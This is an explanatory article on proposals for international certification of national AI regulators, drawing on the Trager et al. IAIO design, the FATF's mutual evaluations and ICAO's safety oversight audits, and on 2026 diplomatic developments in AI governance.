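# International certification of national AI regulators on the model of ICAO and the FATF

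## What does it mean to certify a country's AI regulator?

Certification of national AI regulators is a proposed form of international oversight. An international organisation would examine how a country regulates AI, judge whether its rules and enforcement meet agreed standards, and publish the result. Other governments would use the result to decide what to buy from the country and what to sell to it. No organisation does this for AI, but international bodies have done something close to it for decades in civil aviation and in the fight against money laundering, and the proposals for AI borrow from both.

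To certify a regulator, an international organisation might send a team of inspectors, on loan from the regulators of half a dozen other countries, to spend two weeks in the capital. They would read the AI statute to check that it lets the regulator demand a model from a developer and stop a release, and then ask for case files. They might find that the regulator licensed a company's new model eight days before the results came back from its test of whether the model would help a user break into computer networks. When they asked why, they might learn that the regulator had three people who could run such a test and forty applications waiting. The organisation would then publish a finding that the country falls short and set a deadline for fixing the problems. If the country missed the deadline, other countries would stop admitting products that contain its AI systems and stop selling it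 advanced chips.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, call this approach jurisdictional certification, an international finding that a country's system of regulation meets agreed standards. A country can fail because its regulations are too lax or because it does not enforce them, and a country that fails loses valuable trade. Making permission to trade depend on a certificate is called conditional market access. They propose that a new International AI Organization (IAIO), which has not been created, do the certifying. A certificate would cover only a country's regulation of civilian AI. They exclude AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need a different kind of rules.

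### Products, firms, auditors and countries

A certificate for a country's AI regulator covers a jurisdiction, and is easy to confuse with certificates that cover a product, a firm or a private auditor. When international aviation auditors visit Nairobi, they examine Kenya's civil aviation authority; they do not certify Kenya Airways or any of its aircraft. Product certificates include the one the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued for the design of the Airbus A350. A firm can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. For private auditors, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks that businesses that certify other businesses are competent to do so.

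Unlike a finding about a single product or firm, a finding about a jurisdiction gives foreign governments a reason to trust all of its regulator's approvals. If they trust the regulator, they can accept its decisions without repeating the work. One audit every few years then replaces many separate tests of products and firms, which is attractive where the products change every few months.

The drawback of auditing regulators rather than products is that a sound regulator can still approve an unsafe product. The United States scored well above the world average in international aviation audits, but its Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

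### Limits on compute, capability and use

A national AI regulator is the public body, or more often the group of public bodies, that applies a country's rules to AI developers, data centres and organisations that deploy AI.

A compute limit restricts the computing power used to build an AI system, which regulators usually count in arithmetic operations. A country might, for instance, require a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold at 10^25, but crossing it is legal and gives the developer extra duties.

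Capability limits concern what a model can do. A country could prohibit the release of any model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, regardless of the computing power behind it. Use limits, such as the AI Act's ban on social scoring, concern what people do with a model. The same model may be lawful to use in a hospital but unlawful to use for ranking citizens by their behaviour.

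Computing hardware is much easier for outsiders to see than the rest of this. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories and cross borders with invoices. Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time, takes very large numbers of these chips, housed in data centres whose substations and cooling plant show up on satellite images. A foreign government can therefore make a rough estimate of a country's computing power without that country's help. Smuggling makes the estimate less accurate, as does spreading a training run over several sites. Even an accurate count of chips would not reveal what they are computing.

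A model's capabilities can't be inferred from its hardware, since two models running on identical hardware can differ greatly in what they can do. Regulators have to rely on tests, and the results depend on who runs them, with which tools, for how long, and whether the developer has left the safeguards on. Further training can make those results out of date within weeks. Evidence of how AI systems are used is even more scattered. If a bank in one country screens borrowers with a prohibited system, the evidence is in that country's complaints, inspection reports and court files.

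Limits on capability and use therefore depend on each state's own tests, licences and enforcement. To find out whether those limits are being kept, an international body has to test models itself in every country that has them, or check the people who do the testing. This is the main reason for auditing the regulator. There is probably a political reason too, because a government that would never let foreign inspectors into its leading AI laboratory might let them read its regulator's files. But a regulator with tidy records and weak tests could do well in an audit that looked mostly at those files.

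The physical trail also matters for the penalty, because a government can hold back a shipment of chips at a port more easily than it can block a model that its residents reach over the internet.

### The aviation and money-laundering models

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Its member states agree on minimum standards for matters from pilots' licences to accident investigation, and each state applies them through its own aviation authority. Since 1999, ICAO has sent auditors to check how well the authorities do this, under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), and it publishes a score for each state. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can ban a country's airlines from their airspace when they think its oversight is too weak, and some do.

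The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989, without a treaty. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries assess whether a country has the right laws and, separately, whether those laws work in practice. Countries with serious gaps that agree to a plan to fix them go on a public "grey list". A much smaller number go on a "black list", and the FATF calls on other countries to act against them. Much of the pressure on listed countries comes from foreign banks, which read the lists and may treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

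Trager and colleagues name both bodies as models, along with the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

### Where things stand in December 2026

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 plans for international AI institutions, with functions ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. But according to Natorski, most of what governments had agreed to by mid-2025 was soft law, meaning commitments without legal force that states negotiate and carry out as they see fit.

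The nearest that a group of governments has come to asking for something stronger is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement that the President of the Republic of Finland posted on 21 September. The signatories make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before a model's release (pre-deployment evaluation) and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
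- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore" creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

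The leaders' call to "explore" an institution does not commit anyone to founding one. They also did not specify whether it would verify models, companies' protocols or the work of national regulators, and they attached no trade penalty to a bad result. A government could sign the call in good faith and still oppose jurisdictional certification. However, mandatory testing needs a public authority in each country with the power to require it, and a certifier would audit that authority.

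The list of 21 September carries 22 names, those of Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and of leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. The statement stayed open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them. Neither were the United States and China, the leading AI powers, whose absence matters most because their firms build the frontier models that the call is about.

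The United States and China explained their positions at the UN Security Council on 23 September, in the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). It has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatory countries at its launch in July (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). However, the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the two powers on AI incidents.

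Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council that states should decide on controls over AI at the national level, and that any dialogue should rest on consensus among governments (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Jurisdictional certification would leave the controls with each state, but foreigners would grade them in public, which is much harder to reconcile with Russia's position.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess those capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both ideas would help a certifier, but neither man proposed auditing regulators.

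A more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), followed on 9 November. It lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. Nine states and nine companies signed it. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed this time, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The United States and China again did not, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.

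The declaration creates no institution and has no procedure for checking whether a national authority is competent. Jurisdictional certification is a proposal to fill that gap.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight. He cited aviation as a technology that people trust because governments hold its makers to account. Governments do this by certifying aircraft and firms. A certifier of AI regulators would instead copy ICAO's audits of governments, and Guterres did not call for audits of that kind.

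A vote in the same week suggests how hard agreement would be. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, and it doesn't cover certification. Canada described its objections as mainly procedural, so the split is weak evidence about what states would accept in substance. Still, Norway, whose prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September call, voted against.

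A certifier would also need a written standard for regulators, and countries have yet to agree on one. After 170 countries met in Geneva in July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two of its co-leads, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, asked the UN to draw up a common reference baseline for safety. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) suggests assembling it from existing texts such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the technical standards engineers already use. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora see the baseline as a guide from which each country would choose what to build first. An auditor would need stricter requirements, specific enough to judge whether a country had met them.

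## How would the proposed International AI Organization work?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed design for the IAIO. It assumes that the leading AI states will already regulate developers at home, through licences and legal liability, before the IAIO exists. The IAIO would then check that every certified country applies common minimum standards, and would help other countries build their own regulators.

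The assumption is only partly true so far. The European Union has its AI Act, but in the United States the first laws on frontier models came from states such as California. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in 2026, proposes a federal framework that would build on those state laws.

### From a common standard to a certificate

The IAIO would work with national regulators to write standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. Trager and colleagues expect it to check each country's statutes, its ability to enforce them, and the results, on the model of the FATF, which rates countries on eleven outcomes. Each government could choose its own legal means of meeting the standards.

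The plan called for governments to settle the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit and to develop the standards separately. The proposal cites as a precedent the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month at the end of 1944. That comparison is probably too hopeful, because governments already had a convention on flying from 1919, and nothing similar exists for testing AI models. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, did not take up the plan. The proposal also allowed for a smaller start, in which a few like-minded countries begin and others join later.

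### The three licences

Trager and colleagues sketch one set of standards that the IAIO could begin with. A certified country would have to run three licensing schemes:

- Frontier models: a developer would need a licence to train or release a model that takes more than, for example, 10^24 operations. Before training, it would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware, and it or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to confirm that the training ran on the declared hardware. It would also control access to the released model, for instance by requiring protection against theft or against retraining that removes safeguards.
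- AI firms: a company that trains models above a certain amount of computing, for which the authors give no figure, would need a licence of its own. The regulator would look at its security, how it shares its models and whether it had obeyed the rules before.
- Data centres: an operator with more than, for example, 1,000 data-centre-grade chips would need a licence. It would have to account for every such chip it bought, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. It could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm or project.

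The regulator can compare developers' reports of their training runs with reports from data centres. A developer that hides a run still needs a data centre to run it, and a data centre that takes the job without reporting it risks its own licence. This check is weakest where the same company builds the models and owns the data centre, as Google does. The IAIO could add its own check by keeping a register of where AI chips are and who owns them.

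The scheme is much more specific about compute than about capability or use. Who needs a licence depends on compute, while capability limits would have to come from risk assessments whose content the scheme does not specify. It includes hardly any limits on use beyond requiring data centres to report high-risk customers.

The figures of 10^24 operations and 1,000 chips are illustrations from 2023. The AI Act's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^25 operations, and the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law is a hundred times higher, at 10^26. Both laws require safety documentation and incident reports but no licence, so the IAIO's scheme would be stricter both because it requires a licence and because it applies at a lower threshold.

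GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The frontier was therefore already at twenty times the suggested threshold of 10^24 when the proposal appeared. Today that threshold would cover many models far below the frontier.

Trager and colleagues say the threshold would need regular adjustment, but the right direction isn't obvious. Frontier training runs keep growing, which is a reason to raise it, but developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model just above the threshold in 2023 could have an equally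 capable successor well below it by 2026. An IAIO would have to lower the threshold to track danger, but raise it to regulate only a handful of firms.

The two thresholds are also linked. A thousand of the best chips of 2023, each managing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish a run of 10^24 operations in about a month but would need eight years for a run of 10^26. If the IAIO raised the model threshold to California's level, it would have good reason to raise the data centre threshold too. The paper suggests that regulators might do better to measure a data centre by its total computing speed than by its number of chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order did this, setting the reporting threshold at the equivalent of tens of thousands of chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

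### Import bans and export limits

Certified countries would impose penalties through their own trade laws. The IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone, so it could work without a treaty granting it special authority.

A country would import AI products only if their supply chains involved no uncertified country. Trager and colleagues at one point state this rule very broadly, requiring that any AI used in developing a product be trained in a certified jurisdiction. Read literally, this would bar a car if an engineer had used an uncertified country's model to design the brakes, which customs officers could not detect by inspecting them. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they argue that trade law permits such restrictions. A workable ban would probably have to be much narrower.

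Certified countries would refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified ones. They could also adopt a rule from existing export control groups that no member sells what another member has refused to sell. Certification would make a country eligible for these exports but would not guarantee them. The United States could still deny chips to a certified China for its own reasons, and a government that expects to be refused has less reason to seek certification.

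The proposal's evidence that trade penalties work is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. The successful treaties in that study were mainly about trade and finance. This gives some support to an AI agreement with trade penalties, but the agreement would still be about safety, and treaties on subjects other than trade and finance did much worse.

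### Why members would have to enforce the bans

International agreements are often hard to enforce because a government that punishes an offender loses trade and goodwill, while all the other members share the benefit. Each member would therefore prefer that another do the punishing. This free-rider problem can leave an offender unpunished even when every member disapproves of the violation.

Trager and colleagues propose a rule under which governments would have to act together to spare a country, rather than to punish it. After a transition period, the IAIO would certify a country only if it had written the import bans and export limits into its own law. If the IAIO then withdrew Brazil's certificate, customs officers in every certified country would start refusing the goods that the bans cover, without any government having to decide to act against Brazil. A government that wanted to spare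 Brazil would have to either persuade the others to change the rules or give up its own certificate. Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of shipping regulation under the International Maritime Organization.

Politics can still affect the decision, because someone at the IAIO has to withdraw the certificate and Brazil's allies could lobby there. A member could also pass the required law and then fail to enforce it. Auditors would have to notice this and be willing to penalise it.

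An example shows when a country would want to join. Suppose its AI trade, counting imports and exports, is worth $100 million a year, and meeting the IAIO's standards would cost it $10 million a year. If it stays out, it can't trade with certified countries. It finds other buyers and suppliers for three quarters of that trade and loses the rest.

If certified countries make up half of a country's $100 million in trade, staying out costs it a quarter of $50 million, or $12.5 million, while joining costs $10 million. The two costs are equal when certified countries make up 40% of its trade, since a quarter of $40 million is $10 million. Above 40%, joining costs less than staying out, and each country that joins makes certification more attractive to the rest.

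The same arithmetic can also give countries a reason to leave. Suppose a large market leaves the IAIO, and the certified share of the country's trade falls from 50% to 35%. Staying certified still costs $10 million, but being excluded would now cost only $8.75 million, so the country has reason to leave too. Its departure lowers the certified share of other countries' trade. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. They think the agreement might then shrink to a weaker version, in which members are merely asked to adopt the bans, or might not survive.

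The result depends heavily on how much trade the country would lose if it were excluded. If it could replace nine tenths of the barred trade, joining would break even only when all its trading partners had been certified. Replacing that much is a serious possibility for AI, because people can copy a model or use it over the internet.

The example also leaves out the trade a new member loses by shutting out uncertified countries, as the enforcement rule requires. If its bans also destroy a quarter of that trade, the break-even point rises from 40% to 70%. At 50%, joining would cost $22.5 million and staying out $12.5 million. Automatic enforcement therefore makes the organisation harder to start, and the authors agree that it would take more political will to launch. Some governments might join earlier for protection from unsafe AI, a benefit the example does not count.

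### Small states, large states and the board

Many countries could not staff a regulator able to judge frontier models. The IAIO would offer to monitor firms in these countries directly, at the government's request. Its experts would do the technical work, and the home government would impose any penalties. The country would avoid the cost of building a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data from hackers. It might also enter the certified market sooner.

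Trager and colleagues also expect that certifying such a country would cost the IAIO less. But the IAIO would have a conflict of interest, because it would be certifying a system in which its own staff did the monitoring. The design reduces this conflict by putting certification and monitoring in separate branches. The country's government would still have to be willing to fine or shut down a firm that the monitors found dangerous.

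Large states, whose firms hold the technical secrets, are unlikely to give a foreign-run body much power unless they have influence over it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, reserves board seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could do the same for AI, with the seats changing hands as countries advance or fall behind. Weighted voting or decisions by consensus would also give powerful states more say. But the more say they have, the less reason other countries have to accept the IAIO's judgements, so the proposal also calls for seats for less advanced states, technical experts and civil society.

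They leave the legal form open, although one summary of their design describes an independent non-profit. They consider three options:

- A UN agency like ICAO would have the broadest legitimacy. However, the five permanent members of the Security Council disagree about AI far more than they did about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, and their disputes could paralyse it.
- An independent non-profit could follow ICANN, which runs the internet's system of domain names. It could probably start faster and avoid some of those disputes, but many states have complained that they have too little influence over ICANN.
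- A public-private partnership would put governments, companies and civil society on the same board. Gavi, which funds vaccines in poorer countries, works this way.

A non-profit or partnership would be an odd body to decide whether a country may buy chips. Most governments accept ICANN's decisions because the internet needs a single directory of names, and a bad ruling rarely does them much harm. But a country that lost its IAIO certificate could lose a whole industry. To use its power against a large country, the IAIO would probably need the support of governments, whatever its legal form.

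### Why the design leaves out military AI

Trager and colleagues give practical reasons for the exception for AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Private firms do most frontier development. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues didn't want civilian rules to wait for it. They hope that methods for monitoring civilian AI will later help with military AI.

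A government could exploit the exception by changing who controls a project. It could move a training run from a licensed company to its defence ministry, which would take the run out of the IAIO's jurisdiction even if the chips and engineers stayed the same. The export limits might still apply if certified countries asked who would use the chips, but an auditor of the civilian regulator would have no right to inspect the run.

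### Rival designs from 2023 and 2024

Ho and colleagues, including Trager, proposed a similar body in the same year, called the Advanced AI Governance Organization. They describe a range of powers it could have. Under the mildest option, countries would report on themselves, as they do on climate under the Paris Agreement. Audits of national regulators in the style of ICAO or the FATF would be more intrusive, and inspections of large data centres would be more intrusive still.

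They also discuss incentives other than import bans on uncertified countries. A country that took part might gain access to computing power, or to advanced models from an international partnership set up to share them. For a poor country with few AI exports to lose, that could be a better reason to join than the threat of exclusion. The authors are less confident than the IAIO's designers, and doubt that an international body could write standards as fast as the technology changes. They also think it would be hard to decide which systems to cover, since last year's frontier model may be outdated and widely available.

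Belfield departs further from the aviation model and draws on the nuclear one. The proposed International AI Agency would monitor particular firms and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow large imports of the most advanced chips only by countries that the agency found compliant. Belfield compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits nuclear exports if the receiving country has not accepted the IAEA's safeguards.

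The IAIO needs many large markets to restrict access together, while Belfield's plan needs the cooperation of the few places that dominate the chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Under Belfield's plan, good paperwork would also be less likely to hide problems, because inspectors would look at the projects themselves. But countries would have to accept more foreign scrutiny of their most valuable companies. Belfield thinks the more likely outcome is an agency of US allies that excludes China, one of the two leading AI powers.

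Belfield adds that monitoring countries and monitoring projects differ only in degree. A body that certifies regulators could inspect a sample of data centres to check the accuracy of a regulator's reports, and an agency that inspects projects would still depend on national authorities to act on its findings.

### What later proposals keep and reject

Under the IAIO's export limits, a country with adequate rules becomes eligible for chips. The idea of trading chips for good regulation has met opposition from several sides. Much of the newer debate concerns what the United States and China might agree on between themselves, and a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) rejects any deal in which Washington eases its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme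 risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the talks. It recommends a modest exchange of technical best practice, with no negotiated agreement to enforce.

The Chinese side has objections too. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations and describes export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the IAIO's designers, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led the programme that produced it. A UN-centred body might suit Beijing, but persuading it to accept one that rationed chips would be much harder.

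Martin and Kelly (2026) ask how the United States and China could each be confident that the other was keeping its promises. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues for constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit. If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, reassurance about each other's conduct matters more for the two countries than a threat to their trade.

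In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) calls for a pact that would work without trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and so knows the FATF well.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier cases of cooperation to examine how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, who both worked on the IAIO proposal, co-wrote it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification together. An IAIO could use the same tools to check whether a regulator's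 own tests were any good.

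## How does ICAO audit aviation regulators?

ICAO started its audits in response to a rise in aircraft accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s. It has since audited 187 of its 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024. Audits are compulsory, although governments often postpone them. The auditors examine an aviation authority's laws, staff and files, and visit some airports and companies to see whether the files match what happens there.

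### The questions

An audit starts from a standard list of "protocol questions". The state first answers them about itself on an ICAO website and uploads its evidence. The current edition has 851 questions and lists the evidence auditors should ask for on each (ICAO, *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions*, 2026).

The auditor checks whether the airport regulator has enough staff. The regulator has to show how it worked out the number of people it needs, list its experts in fields such as civil engineering, firefighting and wildlife control, and show that they can keep up with the inspections and approvals. The auditor also checks a sample of recruitment files to see whether staff meet the minimum qualifications.

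The questions fall into nine audit areas. Airworthiness has the most, with 198 questions, followed by aerodromes, aircraft operations, air navigation, personnel licensing and accident investigation. Legislation has 23 questions and the organisation of the authority has 13. The new ninth area, with 16 questions, covers the state safety programme, a government's system for managing aviation risks across the country.

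Each question also tests one of eight "critical elements", the functions that ICAO expects every safety regulator to perform. The table gives ICAO's average scores for 159 states.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that empowers the regulator and gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
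| 3. State system | An authority with defined duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors, and guidance for industry | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
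| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of licence holders afterwards | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely repair of known problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Over ten years, states improved most on the qualifications and training of their staff, by almost 15 points, and least on getting known problems fixed, by two points. Part of the explanation may be that a government can copy rules but has to do its own enforcement, such as making an airline fix its maintenance department. ICAO saw better results on legislation in states that had adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere.

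### The visit and the repair plan

ICAO chooses which states to visit based on risk. It looks at traffic, accident rates, earlier results, the date of the last audit and whether the government has postponed a visit before. The auditors come from a roster of 114 people, many of them on loan from national authorities. A full audit usually takes about two weeks.

ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP*, a set of training slides from 2024, gives the rule for evidence as "Show me". If the state can't produce enough evidence, the auditor marks the question "not satisfactory", even though the regulator may be doing the work. Auditors could settle 265 of the 790 questions in the previous edition from documents alone, but the other 525 required a visit.

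Every unsatisfactory answer becomes a separate finding. The state has 45 days to comment after it receives the draft report, according to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025). It then submits a corrective action plan, and ICAO judges whether the plan would solve the problems. A finding stays open until ICAO has verified that the problem is fixed. For a missing regulation, ICAO's staff can usually do this from Montreal, but for most findings about licensing, inspections or enforcement they need to visit the regulator or meet with it by video.

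In Nigeria's 2023 audit, 53 answers on aerodromes were unsatisfactory and the country scored 57.5% in that area, according to African Pilot (2026). After a validation visit in April 2026, its preliminary aerodrome score was 95.16%. Its overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45%.

Other governments can read the final reports and the individual findings on ICAO's restricted website. The public can compare countries' scores by technical area on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page, but the page doesn't show details such as which inspector lacked which training.

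### What the score measures

ICAO calls the score "effective implementation". It is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions, times 100.

Suppose a country builds no aircraft and its airports get no snow, so only 640 of the audit questions apply to it. If the auditors accept its answers to 480 of them, its score is 480 ÷ 640 = 75%. Correcting any 32 of the remaining answers would raise the score to 80%.

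The equal weighting matters because about half the questions are about preparation. In the 2020 edition, 392 of the 790 questions were about the first five critical elements, which cover laws, organisation, staff and guidance. The other 398 were about licensing, surveillance and the resolution of problems. A country to which every question applied could satisfy all of the first group and only half of the second, and still score 75%. ICAO therefore also calculates a score for the last three elements alone, and another for priority questions (212 in 2020), where a failure suggests that the country may be unable to find or fix dangerous problems.

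ICAO put the global average at 68.67% at the end of 2024. In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) gave 67.71% for the same date, without explaining the difference. Omobola, in Nigeria's *Vanguard*, reported 70.4% in April 2026.

Of the 187 audited states, 133 scored at least 60%. Scores vary much more in individual audit areas. For aerodromes, Singapore scored 100% and Micronesia 0.93% (ICAO, 2026). The scores measure oversight and may not predict accidents.

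### How old a score can be

ICAO used to audit every state on a six-year cycle. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) explained that this was costly and spread the auditors' attention evenly over strong and weak regulators. In 2013 ICAO moved to continuous monitoring, in which states keep their information up to date and ICAO sends teams where it thinks they are most needed, rather than at a standard interval.

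In practice, the gaps between audits have become very long. ICAO completed 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year, and at that rate it would need 16 years to audit all 193 members. It planned 21 audits for 2027, a rate that would cut this to about nine years if they all took place. South Korea's aerodrome score of 98.25% is based on an audit from May 2008, and ICAO scheduled the next one for December 2026. Japan's score of 92.17% dates from 2010.

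An old score can be badly wrong. Of the 89 audits between 2014 and 2024 that ICAO could compare with an earlier one, 39 found that the country's score had fallen, by 15 points on average. A government relying on a foreign regulator's certificate to buy AI products would want a much more recent audit.

States cause some of the delay themselves. By late June 2026, seven governments, including Egypt, Peru and Bangladesh, had obtained postponements of audits planned for that year. If a state postpones repeatedly, ICAO can formally demand information and, in serious cases, issue a public safety warning. ICAO is also short of staff. Experienced employees are retiring, the budget is tight, and the programme depends on experts on loan from governments.

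### Significant safety concerns

A low score is a general warning about the regulator. ICAO issues a stronger warning, called a significant safety concern, when a state creates an immediate risk to international flights by letting the holder of a licence or approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements. For example, an authority might license airlines without checking whether they can maintain their aircraft.

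When ICAO has a concern, it writes to the government, which normally has 15 days to reply with evidence or an immediate remedy. If an ICAO committee confirms the concern, ICAO alerts the other member states through its restricted website. If the problem persists for 90 days, ICAO publishes the warning.

ICAO identified 11 of these concerns from 2022 to 2024, and states resolved five. At the end of 2024, nine were open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One of the nine dated from 2018, so publishing a concern doesn't always get it fixed quickly.

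ICAO also helps states to clear the concerns it raises. Its regional offices agree a plan with the government, send specialists and train inspectors. When the state has sent enough evidence that it has solved the problem, a team goes to check. Kyrgyzstan, which the Paris office covers, needed this kind of help after a 2016 audit led ICAO to raise a concern. ICAO audited the country again in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it no longer had an open concern. Another validation visit was planned for autumn 2026. The EU has banned Kyrgyz airlines since 2006, and the ban was still in force in 2025, after the ICAO concern had been cleared.

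### Who closes the market

ICAO can't ground airlines, so its members decide whether to act on an audit finding, within the limits of the Chicago Convention. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's certificates and licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. An audit finding gives a government grounds to argue that another country has not met that condition.

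The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992. It covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or sell seats on their flights under a US airline's flight number. The FAA applies ICAO's standards and puts each country in one of two categories:

- Category 1 means that the regulator meets the standards. The country's airlines may start and expand services to the United States, subject to the usual permits.
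- Category 2 means that it doesn't. Airlines already flying to the United States can keep their existing services, under closer inspection, but can't add routes. US airlines have to take their own flight numbers off those airlines' flights. An airline with no existing service can't start one with its own aircraft and crews.

The EU air safety list, which dates from 2006, can be much harsher. The European Commission decides which airlines to list after consulting aviation experts from the member governments. The Commission can ban one airline, or every airline that a country's authority has licensed, from flying commercially to the EU or through its airspace. For some airlines, it bans only certain aircraft.

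Under both systems, an airline can usually get around restrictions by hiring an aircraft and crew from an airline in good standing. Neither system stops American or European airlines from flying to the country concerned, so visitors can still arrive on foreign aircraft.

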